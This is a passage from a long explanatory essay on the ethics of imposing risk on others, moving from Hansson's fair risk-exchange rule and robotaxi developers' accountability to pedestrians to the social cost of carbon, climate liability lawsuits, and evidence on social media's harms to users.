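Frick's reasoning is most persuasive when the people at risk also receive the benefit, as the children do. Suppose the benefits of the scattered-risk technology go instead to a separate group of 1,000 owners, who gain £200,000 each. The strongest complaint against approval is then worth £20, and the strongest complaint against refusal is worth £200,000. If only the size of a complaint counts, the technology should be approved. The running example has the same problem even though its harm is certain, because no single victim loses more than £600. Refusing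 to add complaints together protects one person against many, but it can also let a few people with a great deal to gain impose risks and losses on many others. Contractualists can reply that people may object to bearing a loss, however small, for someone else's profit.

### Exchanging risks

Hansson starts from that objection. He holds that everyone has a right not to have their health or property put at risk by others, and then asks what may override it. The right cannot be absolute, because it would then rule out driving, which slightly raises the risk to everyone nearby. Ignoring probabilities below some fixed limit would be arbitrary. Robert Nozick, a philosopher who defended strong individual rights, observed that a tradition which forbids stealing even a pin has no natural place for such a limit.

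Hansson proposes letting people exchange risks. You accept the danger from my driving and I accept the danger from yours, and we are both better off than if neither of us could drive. If the total benefit only had to exceed the total risk, some people could endanger others for their own gain. But requiring each risk to benefit the person exposed to it would forbid a stranger's car journey, which endangers you without benefiting you.

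The risks can differ in kind. One factory may endanger its neighbours to make a product they never use, while a distant factory endangers other people to make something the first group buys. Both groups can gain from this arrangement. However, a society could also give all its dangerous jobs to a lower class whose members were only slightly better off than they would be outside society. To rule this out, Hansson adds that people must receive a fair share of the advantages. His final rule allows people to put someone at risk only within a fair system of exchanged risks that leaves that person better off.

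Hansson's rule directly addresses benefits that go to a few. Keeney (1980) observed in *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* that large projects such as power plants often endanger a small group while a different group benefits. Under the rule, a large total benefit does not justify this unequal risk. The developers would have to show how the people at risk benefit, either from the plant or from other risks that people elsewhere bear for them.

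In the running example, the million receive nothing from the technology, so it is unfair unless they gain elsewhere. A developer should have to show that a rule allowing technologies of this kind leaves the million better off than a rule forbidding them, and that their share is fair. It is not enough to say that the million will inherit medicines and railways from an economy that tolerates new technologies. That argument alone would excuse almost anything, and an economy could keep its medicines and railways while forbidding a technology that takes £600m from a million people to give £200m to a thousand.

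Hansson calls his rule preliminary, and he does not define where one system ends and another begins. The rule also does not rule out a technology that makes people share the same fate, if everyone runs the same risk and receives a fair part of the benefit. Someone who wants to forbid such a technology needs a separate reason, such as the damage that a million deaths would do to the rest of society.

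### AI risks that people cannot refuse

In *Ethical risk for AI*, Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) analyse AI using Hansson's roles of decision-maker, beneficiary and person exposed to risk. One of their two examples is a robotaxi, a self-driving car that carries paying passengers. The developer decides how the car behaves. The passengers benefit from the journey and share its dangers. They depend on the developer, but they chose to ride, and the developer is accountable to them. Pedestrians and other drivers depend on the same decisions without having chosen to take the risk.

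Douglas and colleagues describe the developer's relationship with these other road users as domination, an idea from republican political theory. Someone dominates you if you depend on them, they have more power than you, and no effective rules limit how they use it. Pedestrians can keep robotaxis off their streets only by campaigning for a ban, and apart from the traffic laws they have no say in how the cars drive.

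Pedestrians could make this complaint even if robotaxis injured fewer people than human drivers do, because they would still have no control over a risk that somebody else sets. They would have less reason to complain than if the cars were more dangerous, and a lower risk may well matter more to them than control over it. Hansson's exchange of risks is also harder to find here, because a pedestrian who never uses a robotaxi does not expose the developer to any risk in return.

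According to Douglas and colleagues, a developer avoids domination by accepting obligations to the people at risk, under rules those people know about. It must reduce the risks it controls and account for its decisions afterwards. It is also blameworthy for a crash if it could reasonably have foreseen it and failed to use an effective safeguard. But an obligation the developer can ignore without consequence does not limit its power. For the pedestrians, outside enforcement probably matters more than the developer's own sense of responsibility.

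### What counts as consent

Asking everyone affected for permission works for surgery but not for a technology that affects a million people. Hansson notes that it would give each person a veto over their neighbours' cars and heating. Unanimity is also unlikely, even when a proposal is very popular. If each person independently had only a 1-in-100,000 chance of refusing, the chance that all million agreed would be about 1 in 22,000.

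Philosophers sometimes ask instead what people would agree to under ideal conditions. Hansson replies that reasonable people follow different rules for risky decisions. A cautious person might reject scattered risk because she could die, while her neighbour accepts it because he expects to gain. If a theorist assumes that everyone follows the same rule, that rule already decides the question, so imagining an agreement adds nothing.

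A vote is more practical, but the people who lose it have not consented. Someone who stays in a polluted area because she cannot afford to move has not consented to the pollution either. Most of the million people in the running example could not vote, because they are not yet born. Voting still limits domination, even without everyone's consent, because it lets people at risk influence the rules and remove officials who ignore them.

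Consent also has less force when people do not know what they are agreeing to. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve doubt that an official respects people's autonomy by following preferences based on incomplete information. They add that autonomy covers only choices a person has a right to make. A person's right to accept a risk to her own life does not entitle her to accept one for her neighbours, even if most of them would have agreed.

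### Whether payment makes a risk acceptable

If each of the million would accept £20 for a 1-in-100,000 risk, then £20m in total would satisfy them all, which is £2m per expected death. The same £20m would not satisfy the ten known victims, because hardly anyone would agree to die for £2m. Payment can therefore make a risk spread across many people acceptable to those who bear it, without making a technology whose victims are known in advance any less objectionable.

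The payment can also come afterwards, as £2m for each family that loses someone. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualists cannot explain why victims should receive it. If the risk was a good bet for each person beforehand, someone who is then harmed seems to have no complaint left. An ex ante contractualist might answer that people would want insurance as part of the bargain. That is a good answer when the same people share the risks and the benefits, but it is less convincing when the owners take the profits and other people die, because the owners have no reason of their own to insure anyone else.

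The duty to compensate is easier to explain after a death, because the victim has then suffered an actual loss for other people's benefit. But the money goes to her family, so it cannot make up for her death. Under shared fate, there might be no families left to receive it. A fund that promised £2m for each of a million deaths would also need £2 trillion, which few developers could provide.

Payment is a better remedy in the running example, because the victims lose money or things that money can partly replace. If each received the full £600, or a little more, it would be hard to say that the technology had left them worse off. They could still object that nobody asked their permission, as a homeowner could if a neighbour knocked down her fence and left a cheque. That objection is weaker if the developer had no way to ask, and stronger if it could have asked but expected people to refuse.

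A low price can also be a sign of unfairness. Someone short of money may accept £20 for a risk that a richer person would refuse at £200. The person accepting the risk and the developer paying for it have both agreed, and each is better off by their own standards. But if developers take every dangerous project to poorer towns, the result is close to Hansson's society with a protected upper class and an endangered lower one. His requirement of a fair share would rule that out even if every resident had accepted the payment.

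## Climate change

Climate change has both gaps from the running example, and researchers have measured each. Much of the carbon dioxide (CO2) from burning fossil fuels stays in the atmosphere for centuries. Burke, Zahid and colleagues (2026), as summarised in Nature Asia's *Economics* (2026), estimate that a tonne of CO2 emitted in 1990 had caused $180 of damage worldwide by 2020 and will cause another $1,840 by 2100. On these figures, about 9% of the damage up to 2100 came in the first 30 years.

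Much of the damage also falls in other countries. Burke and colleagues estimate that American emissions since 1990 have cost the world more than $10tn, including about $500bn in India and $330bn in Brazil. These estimates are highly uncertain, and the range for India is $180bn to $1.3tn. Nearly $3tn of the damage fell on the United States, according to Stanford University (2026). So the people who gain from fossil fuels also bear some of the harm, unlike the thousand in the running example. But as a share of national output, the losses are much larger in poor countries.

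### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the present value of the damage from one more tonne of CO2. Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, calculated it in four steps:

1. They projected population, incomes and emissions as far as 2300. In their middle projection, world emissions of CO2 fall to about 40% of today's level by 2100.
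2. They ran a climate model with and without a small extra amount of CO2 in 2020, to find how much the extra CO2 raises temperatures and sea levels in each later year.
3. They put a monetary value on the resulting harm to health, farming, energy use and coasts.
4. They discounted each year's harm to 2020, added up the results and divided by the number of extra tonnes.

They repeated the calculation 10,000 times with different assumptions about growth, the climate and the damage, and took the average.

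| Discount rate in the near term | Average cost per tonne | Range covering 90% of results |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $80 | $12 to $197 |
| 2.5% | $118 | $23 to $280 |
| 2% | $185 | $44 to $413 |
| 1.5% | $308 | $94 to $626 |

Cutting the discount rate from 3% to 2% multiplies the social cost of carbon by 2.3, about as much as it would multiply the present value of a single harm 86 years away. The same cut multiplies the present value of the year-60 harm in the running example by only 1.8. The social cost of carbon rises more because much of the damage from a tonne of CO2 comes after year 60. *Circular A-4* (2025), a journal article about the American guidance of that name, also concludes that this one change can more than double the social cost of carbon.

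Rennert and colleagues prefer the 2% rate. Of the resulting $185, deaths from changes in temperature account for $90 and losses in farming for $84. Rising seas add only $2, partly because seas respond slowly and partly because the model assumes that coastal communities adapt in the best possible way. The estimate excludes harms outside the four categories, such as the loss of wildlife.

The discount rate also accounts for most of the difference from older estimates. The 2016 version of Nordhaus's DICE model gave $44. Newer projections and climate science, with a rate of 3%, raised this to $59, and newer research on damage to $80. Lowering the rate to 2% added the remaining $105, about three quarters of the total increase.

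### How far the estimates can be trusted

Other researchers get very different results. In *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, the 2023 version of DICE gives a social cost of carbon of $66 a tonne if countries roughly continue their present policies. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* (2025) got figures from $26 to $1,800 by varying the discount rate, the future temperature and the assumed damage. Replacing Nordhaus's damage assumptions with more pessimistic ones roughly tripled the cost, so the old dispute between Stern and Nordhaus about discounting covers only part of the disagreement.

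*Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* (Tol, 2025) reviewed estimates published from 1980 to 2023 and found an average of about $200 to $250 per tonne of carbon. The abstract mistakenly converts this to $700 to $900 per tonne of CO2. A tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of CO2, so the correct range is about $55 to $68 per tonne of CO2. Tol's range is well below Rennert and colleagues' figure, but it is for emissions in 2010 and is in 2010 dollars.

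Tol also finds signs that earlier results influenced later studies, which may have pushed estimates up. Almost half of the papers come from the United States, about a fifth from Britain, and none from Africa or Latin America, so the economists who decide how much weight to give climate damage seldom live where it is worst.

Estimates of the social cost of carbon are much higher if they assume that a hot year slows economic growth rather than just reducing output temporarily. In Tol's review, the difference is about $72 per tonne of CO2. Evidence for an effect on growth comes from comparing past weather with economic records, and small errors in those records can greatly change the results.

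A prominent study of this kind had to be withdrawn. In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research predicted in *Nature* that climate change would cost $38tn a year by 2049. Critics found anomalies in the data for Uzbekistan. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that the study's original projection for 2100 was about three times as high as those of earlier research, and that removing Uzbekistan brought its results close to the earlier ones. Another critic, Christof Schötz, showed that the study understated its uncertainty because it treated regions with linked economies as more independent than they are.

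The three researchers retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. They now estimate that incomes will be 17% lower after 26 years than they would otherwise have been. The original estimate was 19%, with a narrower range of uncertainty. Schötz says the revision does not solve the problem he raised. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) says that the revised damages still exceed the cost of cutting emissions, and that the researchers will submit the new version for peer review.

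The mistake also reached a network of central banks and financial supervisors, which had just used the paper to update its climate scenarios, according to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*. The mistake does not affect the $185 figure, which Rennert and colleagues published two years earlier using other research on climate damage. But it is a good reason to distrust any single estimate of how climate change will affect economic growth.

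### The American figure

Governments use the social cost of carbon to decide whether a rule is worth its cost. Suppose a standard for lorries would cut emissions at a cost of $100 a tonne and have no other benefits. Its costs would exceed its benefits at $51 a tonne, the figure the US government used at the start of Joe Biden's presidency with a 3% discount rate, but not at $190, the figure his administration later adopted with a 2% rate.

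In May 2025 the White House told agencies to stop putting a price on climate damage unless a statute plainly required it. Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, reports that Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of regulation, called the figures politicised and poorly founded in science. Clark wrote in his memo that agencies would still need such figures in "few to none" of their cases, according to Argus Media's *White House ends use of carbon cost* (2025). In those cases, agencies are to do the minimum the law requires and count only damage within the United States.

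The Trump administration has not restored the $190 figure. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for federal limits on vehicle emissions. Agencies now have fewer climate rules to which they could apply any figure.

The White House argued that estimates of climate damage were too uncertain to use. They are uncertain, but leaving the damage out of the calculation has the same effect as valuing it at zero, which is a poor guess. Only 1.6% of the estimates in Tol's review show a net benefit from an extra tonne of emissions. An agency worried about precision could publish a range.

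The instruction to count only domestic damage is easier to defend, since governments answer to their own citizens. It would lower the figure for a tonne emitted in 2025 to between $29 and $79 at a 2% rate, according to values in *Large-Scale Carbon Removal Will Create Public Health, Economic, and Climate Trade-Offs* (2026). But if every country did the same, all of them would cut emissions too little, which is the prisoner's dilemma that Gardiner described.

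### What waiting costs

*The welfare cost of delayed climate policy* (Daniel, Litterman and colleagues, working paper, October 2026) estimates what the world loses by delaying a price on carbon. In the model, governments keep the price at or near zero for some years and then raise it to the best available level. With a best price in 2025 of about $190 a tonne, compensating people for a ten-year delay would take about $3.6tn in each year of the delay, equivalent to about 4% of the world's annual consumption.

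Under the Ramsey rule, a higher η makes people more averse to risk but also raises the discount rate if the economy is growing. Daniel and colleagues use a formula that separates the two effects, so people in their model can pay a lot to avoid a climate disaster without giving less weight to everything that happens later. The size of the loss depends on how strongly people are assumed to dislike risk.

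A modest carbon price of about $63 a tonne in 2025 would cut emissions by about 30%. That is roughly half the optimal cut, but it would avoid about two thirds of the loss from doing nothing, because the first cuts are usually the cheapest. A government that doubts the $190 figure therefore still has good reason to charge for emissions.

Raising the price later does not undo the harm done in the meantime. Removing CO2 from the air could undo some of it, but Burke and colleagues find that removal prevents less damage the longer it comes after the emission. In the earlier example, a regulator could forbid a technology until research was complete. Waiting for better evidence is less attractive with climate change, because emissions are hard to reverse and continue while governments wait.

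### Whose emissions caused the warming

*High-income groups disproportionately contribute to climate extremes worldwide* (Schöngart, Nicholls et al., 2025) estimates how much of recent warming came from the world's richest people. The study removed one income group's emissions from the 1990 to 2019 total and ran a simple climate model 600 times to estimate how warm the world would have been in 2020 without them. A second model converted the global result into local heat and drought.

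| Income group | Share of warming from 1990 to 2020 | Contribution per person, compared with the world average |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 10% | 65% | 6.5 times |
| Richest 1% | 20% | 20 times |
| Richest 0.1% | 8% | 77 times |

The world warmed by 0.61°C over this period. It would have warmed by 2.9°C if everyone had emitted as much as the average person in the richest 10%, and hardly at all if everyone had emitted as much as the average person in the poorest half.

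Climate change affects places that emitted little. Before industrialisation, the Amazon and south-east Africa would each have had an extremely hot peak-summer month about once a century. Emissions from the richest 10% of Americans since 1990 have added about 2.5 such months per century in each region.

The richest 10% of the world includes many people who would not call themselves rich. According to *Poverty eradication in a carbon constrained world* (2017), anyone with more than about $23 a day in 2010 (about $8,400 a year), after adjusting for local prices, belonged to this group. It therefore included most people in rich countries.

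The shares also depend on who is held responsible for a factory's emissions. Schöngart and colleagues assign most emissions to consumers but those from investment to the owners of firms, and investment is the main way the richest 1% add to extreme heat in other regions. Assigning these emissions to the factory's customers instead would give the richest a smaller share. The researchers also had to assume that every income group emits the same mix of gases. These choices could change the percentages considerably, but probably not the conclusion that a minority caused most of the warming.

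Heat harms the poor more than the rich. *Globally unequal effect of extreme heat on economic growth* (2022) puts the losses from human-caused extreme heat at 8% of annual income per person in the poorest tenth of regions and 3.5% in the richest tenth. Poor regions tend to be hot already, so further heat does more damage there.

### Heat over a lifetime

*Global emergence of unprecedented lifetime exposure to climate extremes* (Grant, Vanderkelen and colleagues, 2025) combines climate models with population data to estimate how many extreme events people born in different years will live through. It defines a person's exposure as unprecedented if it exceeds what 99.99% of people would have experienced in the pre-industrial climate.

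Someone born in Brussels in 1960 can expect three extreme heatwaves in a lifetime, below the limit of six. Someone born there in 2020 can expect 11 if the world warms by 1.5°C by 2100, 18 at 2.5°C and 26 at 3.5°C. Part of the difference between the generations may come from longer lives, which give people more time to experience heatwaves. *Increasing lifetime exposure to extreme fire weather under climate change in Europe* (2026) separates the effect of longer lives from that of climate change for fire weather by calculating what each generation would face if conditions had stayed as they were in 1950 to 1970.

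Worldwide, about 16% of people born in 1960 will have unprecedented exposure to heatwaves, whatever happens to emissions. For those born in 2020, the share is 52% with 1.5°C of warming and 92% with 3.5°C. Limiting warming to 1.5°C instead of the 2.7°C expected under current policies would spare 613 million people born between 2003 and 2020 this exposure.

These estimates count the events that occur where people live but don't account for adaptation. Air conditioning, for example, can make heatwaves much less dangerous without reducing their number. Poorer people are less able to protect themselves and are also more exposed. Under current policies, 95% of the most deprived fifth of those born in 2020 will have unprecedented exposure to heatwaves, compared with 78% of the least deprived fifth.

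Yet limiting warming to 1.5°C would spare more of the least deprived children from unprecedented heat than of the most deprived. This is probably because many of the poorest children live in the tropics, where even 1.5°C of warming would expose them to such heat. These children will need help adapting as well as emissions cuts.

A child born in 2020 is already alive in 2026, so the non-identity problem gives no reason to dismiss her complaint about that year's emissions. She is too young to vote, but a lawyer can represent her.

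### Tracing damage to companies

Courts often ask whether a claimant would have suffered the harm "but for" the defendant's actions. In *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, Callahan and Mankin (2025) try to answer this question for fossil fuel producers. They remove one company's emissions from a climate model, estimate how much cooler the five hottest days of each year would have been in each region, and calculate how much more those regions would have earned.

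*Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (2025) estimates that emissions from 111 producers caused $28tn of losses from extreme heat between 1991 and 2020 (range $12tn to $49tn). Chevron's share is $1.98tn ($0.79tn to $3.57tn) and Saudi Aramco's is $2.05tn. The estimate assumes that economies recover within a few years of a hot year, so it does not depend on permanent damage to growth. It excludes losses from floods, storms and rising seas. *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (2025) examined 213 heatwaves and found that 14 of 180 producers had contributed as much to them as the other 166 together.

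The largest doubt about Callahan and Mankin's calculation is that it holds the rest of the oil trade constant. If Chevron had never existed, other producers would probably have sold much of the oil instead. The calculation therefore measures the effect of the emissions, which is not quite the same as the effect of the company's decisions.

Callahan and Mankin attribute emissions from burning fuel to the company that sold it, whereas Schöngart and colleagues would assign the emissions from a car's petrol to the driver. Either approach may be reasonable, but adding the two sets of results together would count the same emissions twice.

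The amount a producer might owe also depends on the year from which its emissions are counted. For a producer of 5% of the world's emissions, the losses are $4.2tn if a court counts from 1850, $3.3tn from 1977, when ExxonMobil's scientists made their first reported successful forecast of warming, and $2.5tn from 1990. A company has a better excuse for emissions made before anyone understood the danger, but that excuse weakens if its own scientists had already forecast the warming.

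### The case for fossil fuels

Callahan and Mankin accept that fossil fuels have "produced immense prosperity", but they do not subtract that prosperity from the damage. Much of the prosperity reached poor people. Coal powered the growth that lifted hundreds of millions of people in China out of poverty, and natural gas is the main raw material for the fertiliser that helps feed much of the world. This differs from the running example, in which the million receive nothing.

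Under Hansson's rule, which allows a risk only as part of a fair system that benefits those exposed, these benefits help to justify past emissions more than future ones. A government now has to weigh the benefits of one more tonne against its damage, and cleaner sources can supply many of the same benefits. Ending extreme poverty would also require little extra CO2. The more than one billion people in extreme poverty in 2010 caused less than 4% of carbon emissions, so doubling their emissions would have raised the world total by less than 4%.

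People born later may also be richer than we are. Rennert and colleagues' middle projection is that income per person will grow by an average of 0.88% a year until 2300, which would make people in 2100 about twice as rich as those in 2020. Their $185 estimate already accounts for this growth by linking the discount rate to it, so growth is no reason to reduce the estimate again. At 0.17% a year, the bottom of their range, people in 2100 would be only 15% richer than those in 2020.

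The evidence that fast cuts can be expensive is stronger. *Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026) compares several ways of reducing emissions in an economic model. Relying on an immediate carbon price alone is very costly, a broader set of immediate measures costs much less, and a gradually tightening cap on firms costs least. This can be consistent with Daniel and colleagues' result, because starting now can be worth a great deal even if tightening limits gradually is the cheapest way to do it.

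Emissions cuts also cost particular people money. Oil and coal reserves lose value when their owners can no longer expect to sell them, and miners and towns that depend on the reserves lose income. As Olson's logic predicts, those with a lot to lose lobby hard. A carbon price can take a larger share of income from poor households, which spend more of their budgets on energy. Whether the government returns the revenue to these households matters as much to them as the price itself.

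### What courts have decided

Oil companies have often persuaded courts that nobody can trace climate damage to them, because many other activities also cause warming, according to Dartmouth's *Science lays out framework to assess climate liability of fossil fuel majors* (2025). Insurance Journal (2025) reported in May that only a small fraction of climate lawsuits worldwide had succeeded and none had led to damages.

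Later that month, a German appeal court ruled on a claim by Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer whose home lies below a glacial lake. He wanted RWE, a German energy company, to pay about 0.5% of the cost of protecting his town from a flood, in line with its share of historical industrial emissions. The judges accepted that a large emitter could in principle have to pay. But they dismissed his claim because they estimated only about a 1% chance that a flood would reach his house within 30 years. The decision therefore depended on the likelihood of future harm rather than on the science of attribution.

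On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' highest court, gave its opinion on what countries owe each other over climate change. The UN General Assembly had asked for it after a campaign led by Vanuatu, a Pacific island state. The judges agreed unanimously on several points:

- Every country has a duty under customary international law to take serious care to prevent significant harm to the climate. Leaving a climate treaty does not end this duty.
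- A country may break the law by failing to control emissions, including by licensing or subsidising fossil fuels.
- A country that breaks the law must stop, and may have to compensate those it has harmed.
- The fact that many countries contributed to the damage does not excuse any one of them.

The court also said that countries should consider the interests of future generations when they interpret their duties, although it did not treat this as a separate duty. Those interests therefore carry some weight in legal argument, but people not yet born still have nobody to bring a claim for them.

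To win compensation, a country must show a sufficiently direct and certain link between another country's unlawful conduct and its own loss. Studies like Burke and colleagues' can help establish this link, but they do not determine how much is owed. India could not simply claim $500bn from the United States, because not all American emissions were unlawful. A court would first have to decide how much the United States should have emitted, and from what date. Burke and colleagues also say that compensation is a moral and legal question.

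The opinion is not binding, and the court can hear a dispute between two countries only if both accept its jurisdiction. The United States and China, the two largest emitters, do not accept its jurisdiction in general. The opinion is therefore more likely to have an effect through national courts, which can use it when they interpret their own law.

Some of those courts have since moved in the same direction, though it is hard to know how much the opinion contributed. In December 2025 a Swiss court agreed to hear a claim against the cement company Holcim by four residents of Pari, a low-lying Indonesian island. The residents want Holcim to pay part of the cost of their flood damage and flood protection, and to cut its emissions. The court has not yet ruled on the claim itself.

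In January 2026 a court in The Hague ruled that the Netherlands had discriminated against the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, by protecting them less well from climate change than people in the European part of the country. The court ordered the government to set binding targets for cutting emissions. The islanders could sue their own government, an advantage that the residents of Pari lack.

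## Social media platforms

Social media fits the pattern of the running example less closely than climate change does, because the people at risk also enjoy much of the benefit. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) puts the number of users at over five billion and their average use at more than two hours a day. Most users pay nothing. Advertisers pay for their attention, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, took in about $201bn in 2025. The size of the harm is also disputed, whereas the £600m loss in the running example is certain.

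The benefits and harms of social media are still partly separated, both in time and in who experiences them. A teenager who watches videos until two in the morning enjoys them that night and struggles at school the next day, and any effect on her development may take years to appear. Some harm also falls on people who do not use the platforms, including classmates who miss what everyone else is discussing and, in a few countries, victims of violence that users incited online.

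### Using it more than intended

In 2020 Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment to measure how much of their social media use people would prefer to avoid. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, its members still spent 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that social media use is partly a habit.

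The researchers also let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits, which took effect the next day. The limits were optional, but 89% of the group set them, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people would pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Their willingness to pay to restrict themselves is a sign of present bias.

A model fitted to these results suggests that, without self-control problems, people would use social media 31% less on average, or 48 fewer minutes a day. These problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

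Allcott and colleagues value the loss from this overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20bn a year for all American users. That is only about 27 cents per hour of overuse. The figure is low because the first few minutes beyond what someone planned are worth nearly as much to them as whatever they would have done instead. Other estimates put the value Americans get from a single platform at $50bn to more than $300bn a year, so people can overuse a product and still be glad to have it.

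The participants were adults who had answered Facebook advertisements, and the experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos filled most feeds. The researchers also guided people through setting their limits, so a tool that people had to find in a settings menu would probably have a smaller effect.

### Why people stay on a platform they would rather abolish

Economists usually value a platform by asking how much someone would have to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps using it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) also asked how much people would have to be paid if everyone left together. They surveyed more than 1,000 American college students in 2023. The students' answers could lead to real payments and deactivations, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

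| Average answer from current users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they would need to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they would need to leave if the other participants at their university had the same offer | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participants, including themselves, to leave | $24 | $6 |

If a campus without TikTok has a value of zero, using TikTok while others use it is worth −$24 to the average user, because she would pay $24 to remove it from campus. If she quit while others stayed, she would be another $55 worse off, at −$79. She therefore keeps using TikTok, although she would be better off if it did not exist. Her choice is not a mistake, and she would make it even with perfect self-control. The usual method gives a benefit of $55 because it compares using TikTok with being the only one without it.

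This is the same prisoner's dilemma that Gardiner described among polluting countries. But students and parents, unlike people in different centuries, can make agreements with each other. Allcott and colleagues describe Wait Until 8th, an American pledge not to give children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, when they are about 14. The pledge takes effect only once ten families in the same school year have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a smartphone. More than 145,000 families have joined.

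*Product market traps in social media* (2026), a later brief by Bursztyn and colleagues, reports that 83% of the students who did not use TikTok would also pay something to have it switched off on campus. Other students' use imposes an ordinary externality on them. Among users who wanted their platform gone, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. Map apps, which the researchers tested for comparison, kept a large positive value even when everyone would lose them.

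A company in such a market can gain users by making it more unpleasant not to use its product, without improving the product itself. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles instead of blue, making it obvious who doesn't own an iPhone.

The exact sums deserve some caution. Only about half of the students who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and the sample had a higher share of women than the platforms do. A month's break on one campus also differs from abolishing a platform. When asked directly, 33% of TikTok users preferred a world without it, although 60% had been willing to pay for the joint deactivation. Among Instagram users, 57% preferred a world without it, and 46% had been willing to pay. The students' answers are good evidence that the usual method overstates what platforms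 are worth, but weaker evidence that Instagram, at −$6, does its users more harm than good.

### What the companies knew

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published internal Facebook research that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had copied. On a slide from 2019, company researchers wrote that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. For 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who had the problem thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt. Both findings rely on teenagers' beliefs about what caused their feelings, so neither is strong evidence of Instagram's effects.

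Meta also ran an experiment in 2020, called Project Mercury, according to court filings unsealed in November 2025 in a case brought by American school districts. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta ended the project without publishing it. The company says the method was flawed because people who already believed Facebook was bad for them would feel better after stopping. That objection is reasonable, and it also applies to most independent experiments of this kind, but it would have been more convincing if Meta had published the study and let other researchers judge it.

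The same filings describe how Meta weighed safety against growth. By 2019 its researchers were recommending that Instagram make teenagers' accounts private by default, so that adult strangers could not easily contact them. The growth team calculated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year as a result. Meta made new accounts private for under-16s in 2021 and extended the setting to all teenagers in 2024. The company says the plaintiffs picked misleading quotations and ignored a decade of work on safety. Plaintiffs choose the most damaging documents they can find, but the delay of several years is documented.

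According to documents made public in a Kentucky lawsuit in 2024, TikTok tested a screen-time prompt that appeared after an hour of use. Teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. TikTok judged the tool's success partly by whether press coverage improved public trust in the company. The company said the documents were outdated and quoted out of context. The 1.5-minute fall was much smaller than the 22-minute fall in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, although their participants were adults who had volunteered to take part.

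At the Los Angeles trial in early 2026, lawyers showed jurors an internal estimate that about four million children under Instagram's minimum age of 13 had been on the platform in 2015. They also showed an email from that year in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set a goal of increasing the time people spent on the company's apps. Zuckerberg testified that Meta had since dropped such goals and that many children lie about their age.

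### The dispute over young people

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, made the best-known case against the platforms in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). Depression and self-harm among teenagers rose in the United States and several other countries in the early 2010s, just as smartphones replaced basic phones. The rise was steepest among girls, who use social media more than boys do, and girls who use it heavily are more likely to be depressed. Haidt argues that phones take time from sleep and friends and break up attention. He also thinks much of the harm happens to whole groups, since a girl without a phone still loses out if her friends spend the afternoon on theirs.

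Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, replied in *Nature* that studies mostly find small and mixed effects, and that unhappiness may lead teenagers to use social media more. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the differences in their wellbeing. Przybylski and Matti Vuorre later examined 72 countries, using data that Facebook supplied, and found no sign that wellbeing fell as Facebook spread.

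Haidt objects that the 0.4% figure combines boys with girls and social media with television, which could hide a larger effect on girls. The criticism is fair, but it does not show whether social media use lowers well-being or low well-being leads to more social media use.

Two recent studies that followed children over time reached different conclusions about whether heavier social media use predicts later depression. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) tracked nearly 12,000 American children from the age of nine or ten. When a child's social media use rose, depressive symptoms tended to rise the following year, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. Qiqi Cheng and colleagues at the University of Manchester followed 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 and found no evidence that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression a year later.

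Experiments give better evidence about the direction of cause. In the largest, published in 2025, Allcott and many colleagues paid some 35,000 American adults to stop using Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election. Stopping improved their emotional state by about 0.05 standard deviations, which is small compared with how much people normally differ. In the self-control experiment, the payments to cut use raised wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration, with no clear effect on depression or anxiety. Allcott and colleagues note that this is still 25% to 40% of the effect of psychological interventions such as self-help or group therapy. A 2025 review by Laura Lemahieu and colleagues combined ten experiments on giving up social media and found no reliable effect on mood or life satisfaction.

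These experiments may understate the harm that Haidt has in mind. Almost all the participants were adults, and each left while their friends stayed, which students in the TikTok study would have needed $55 to do. A better test is to study a platform's arrival in a whole community, as Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin did in 2022 by comparing American colleges that got Facebook at different dates between 2004 and 2006. Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. That effect is larger than most found when individuals quit, but still modest, and Facebook was then a very different product.

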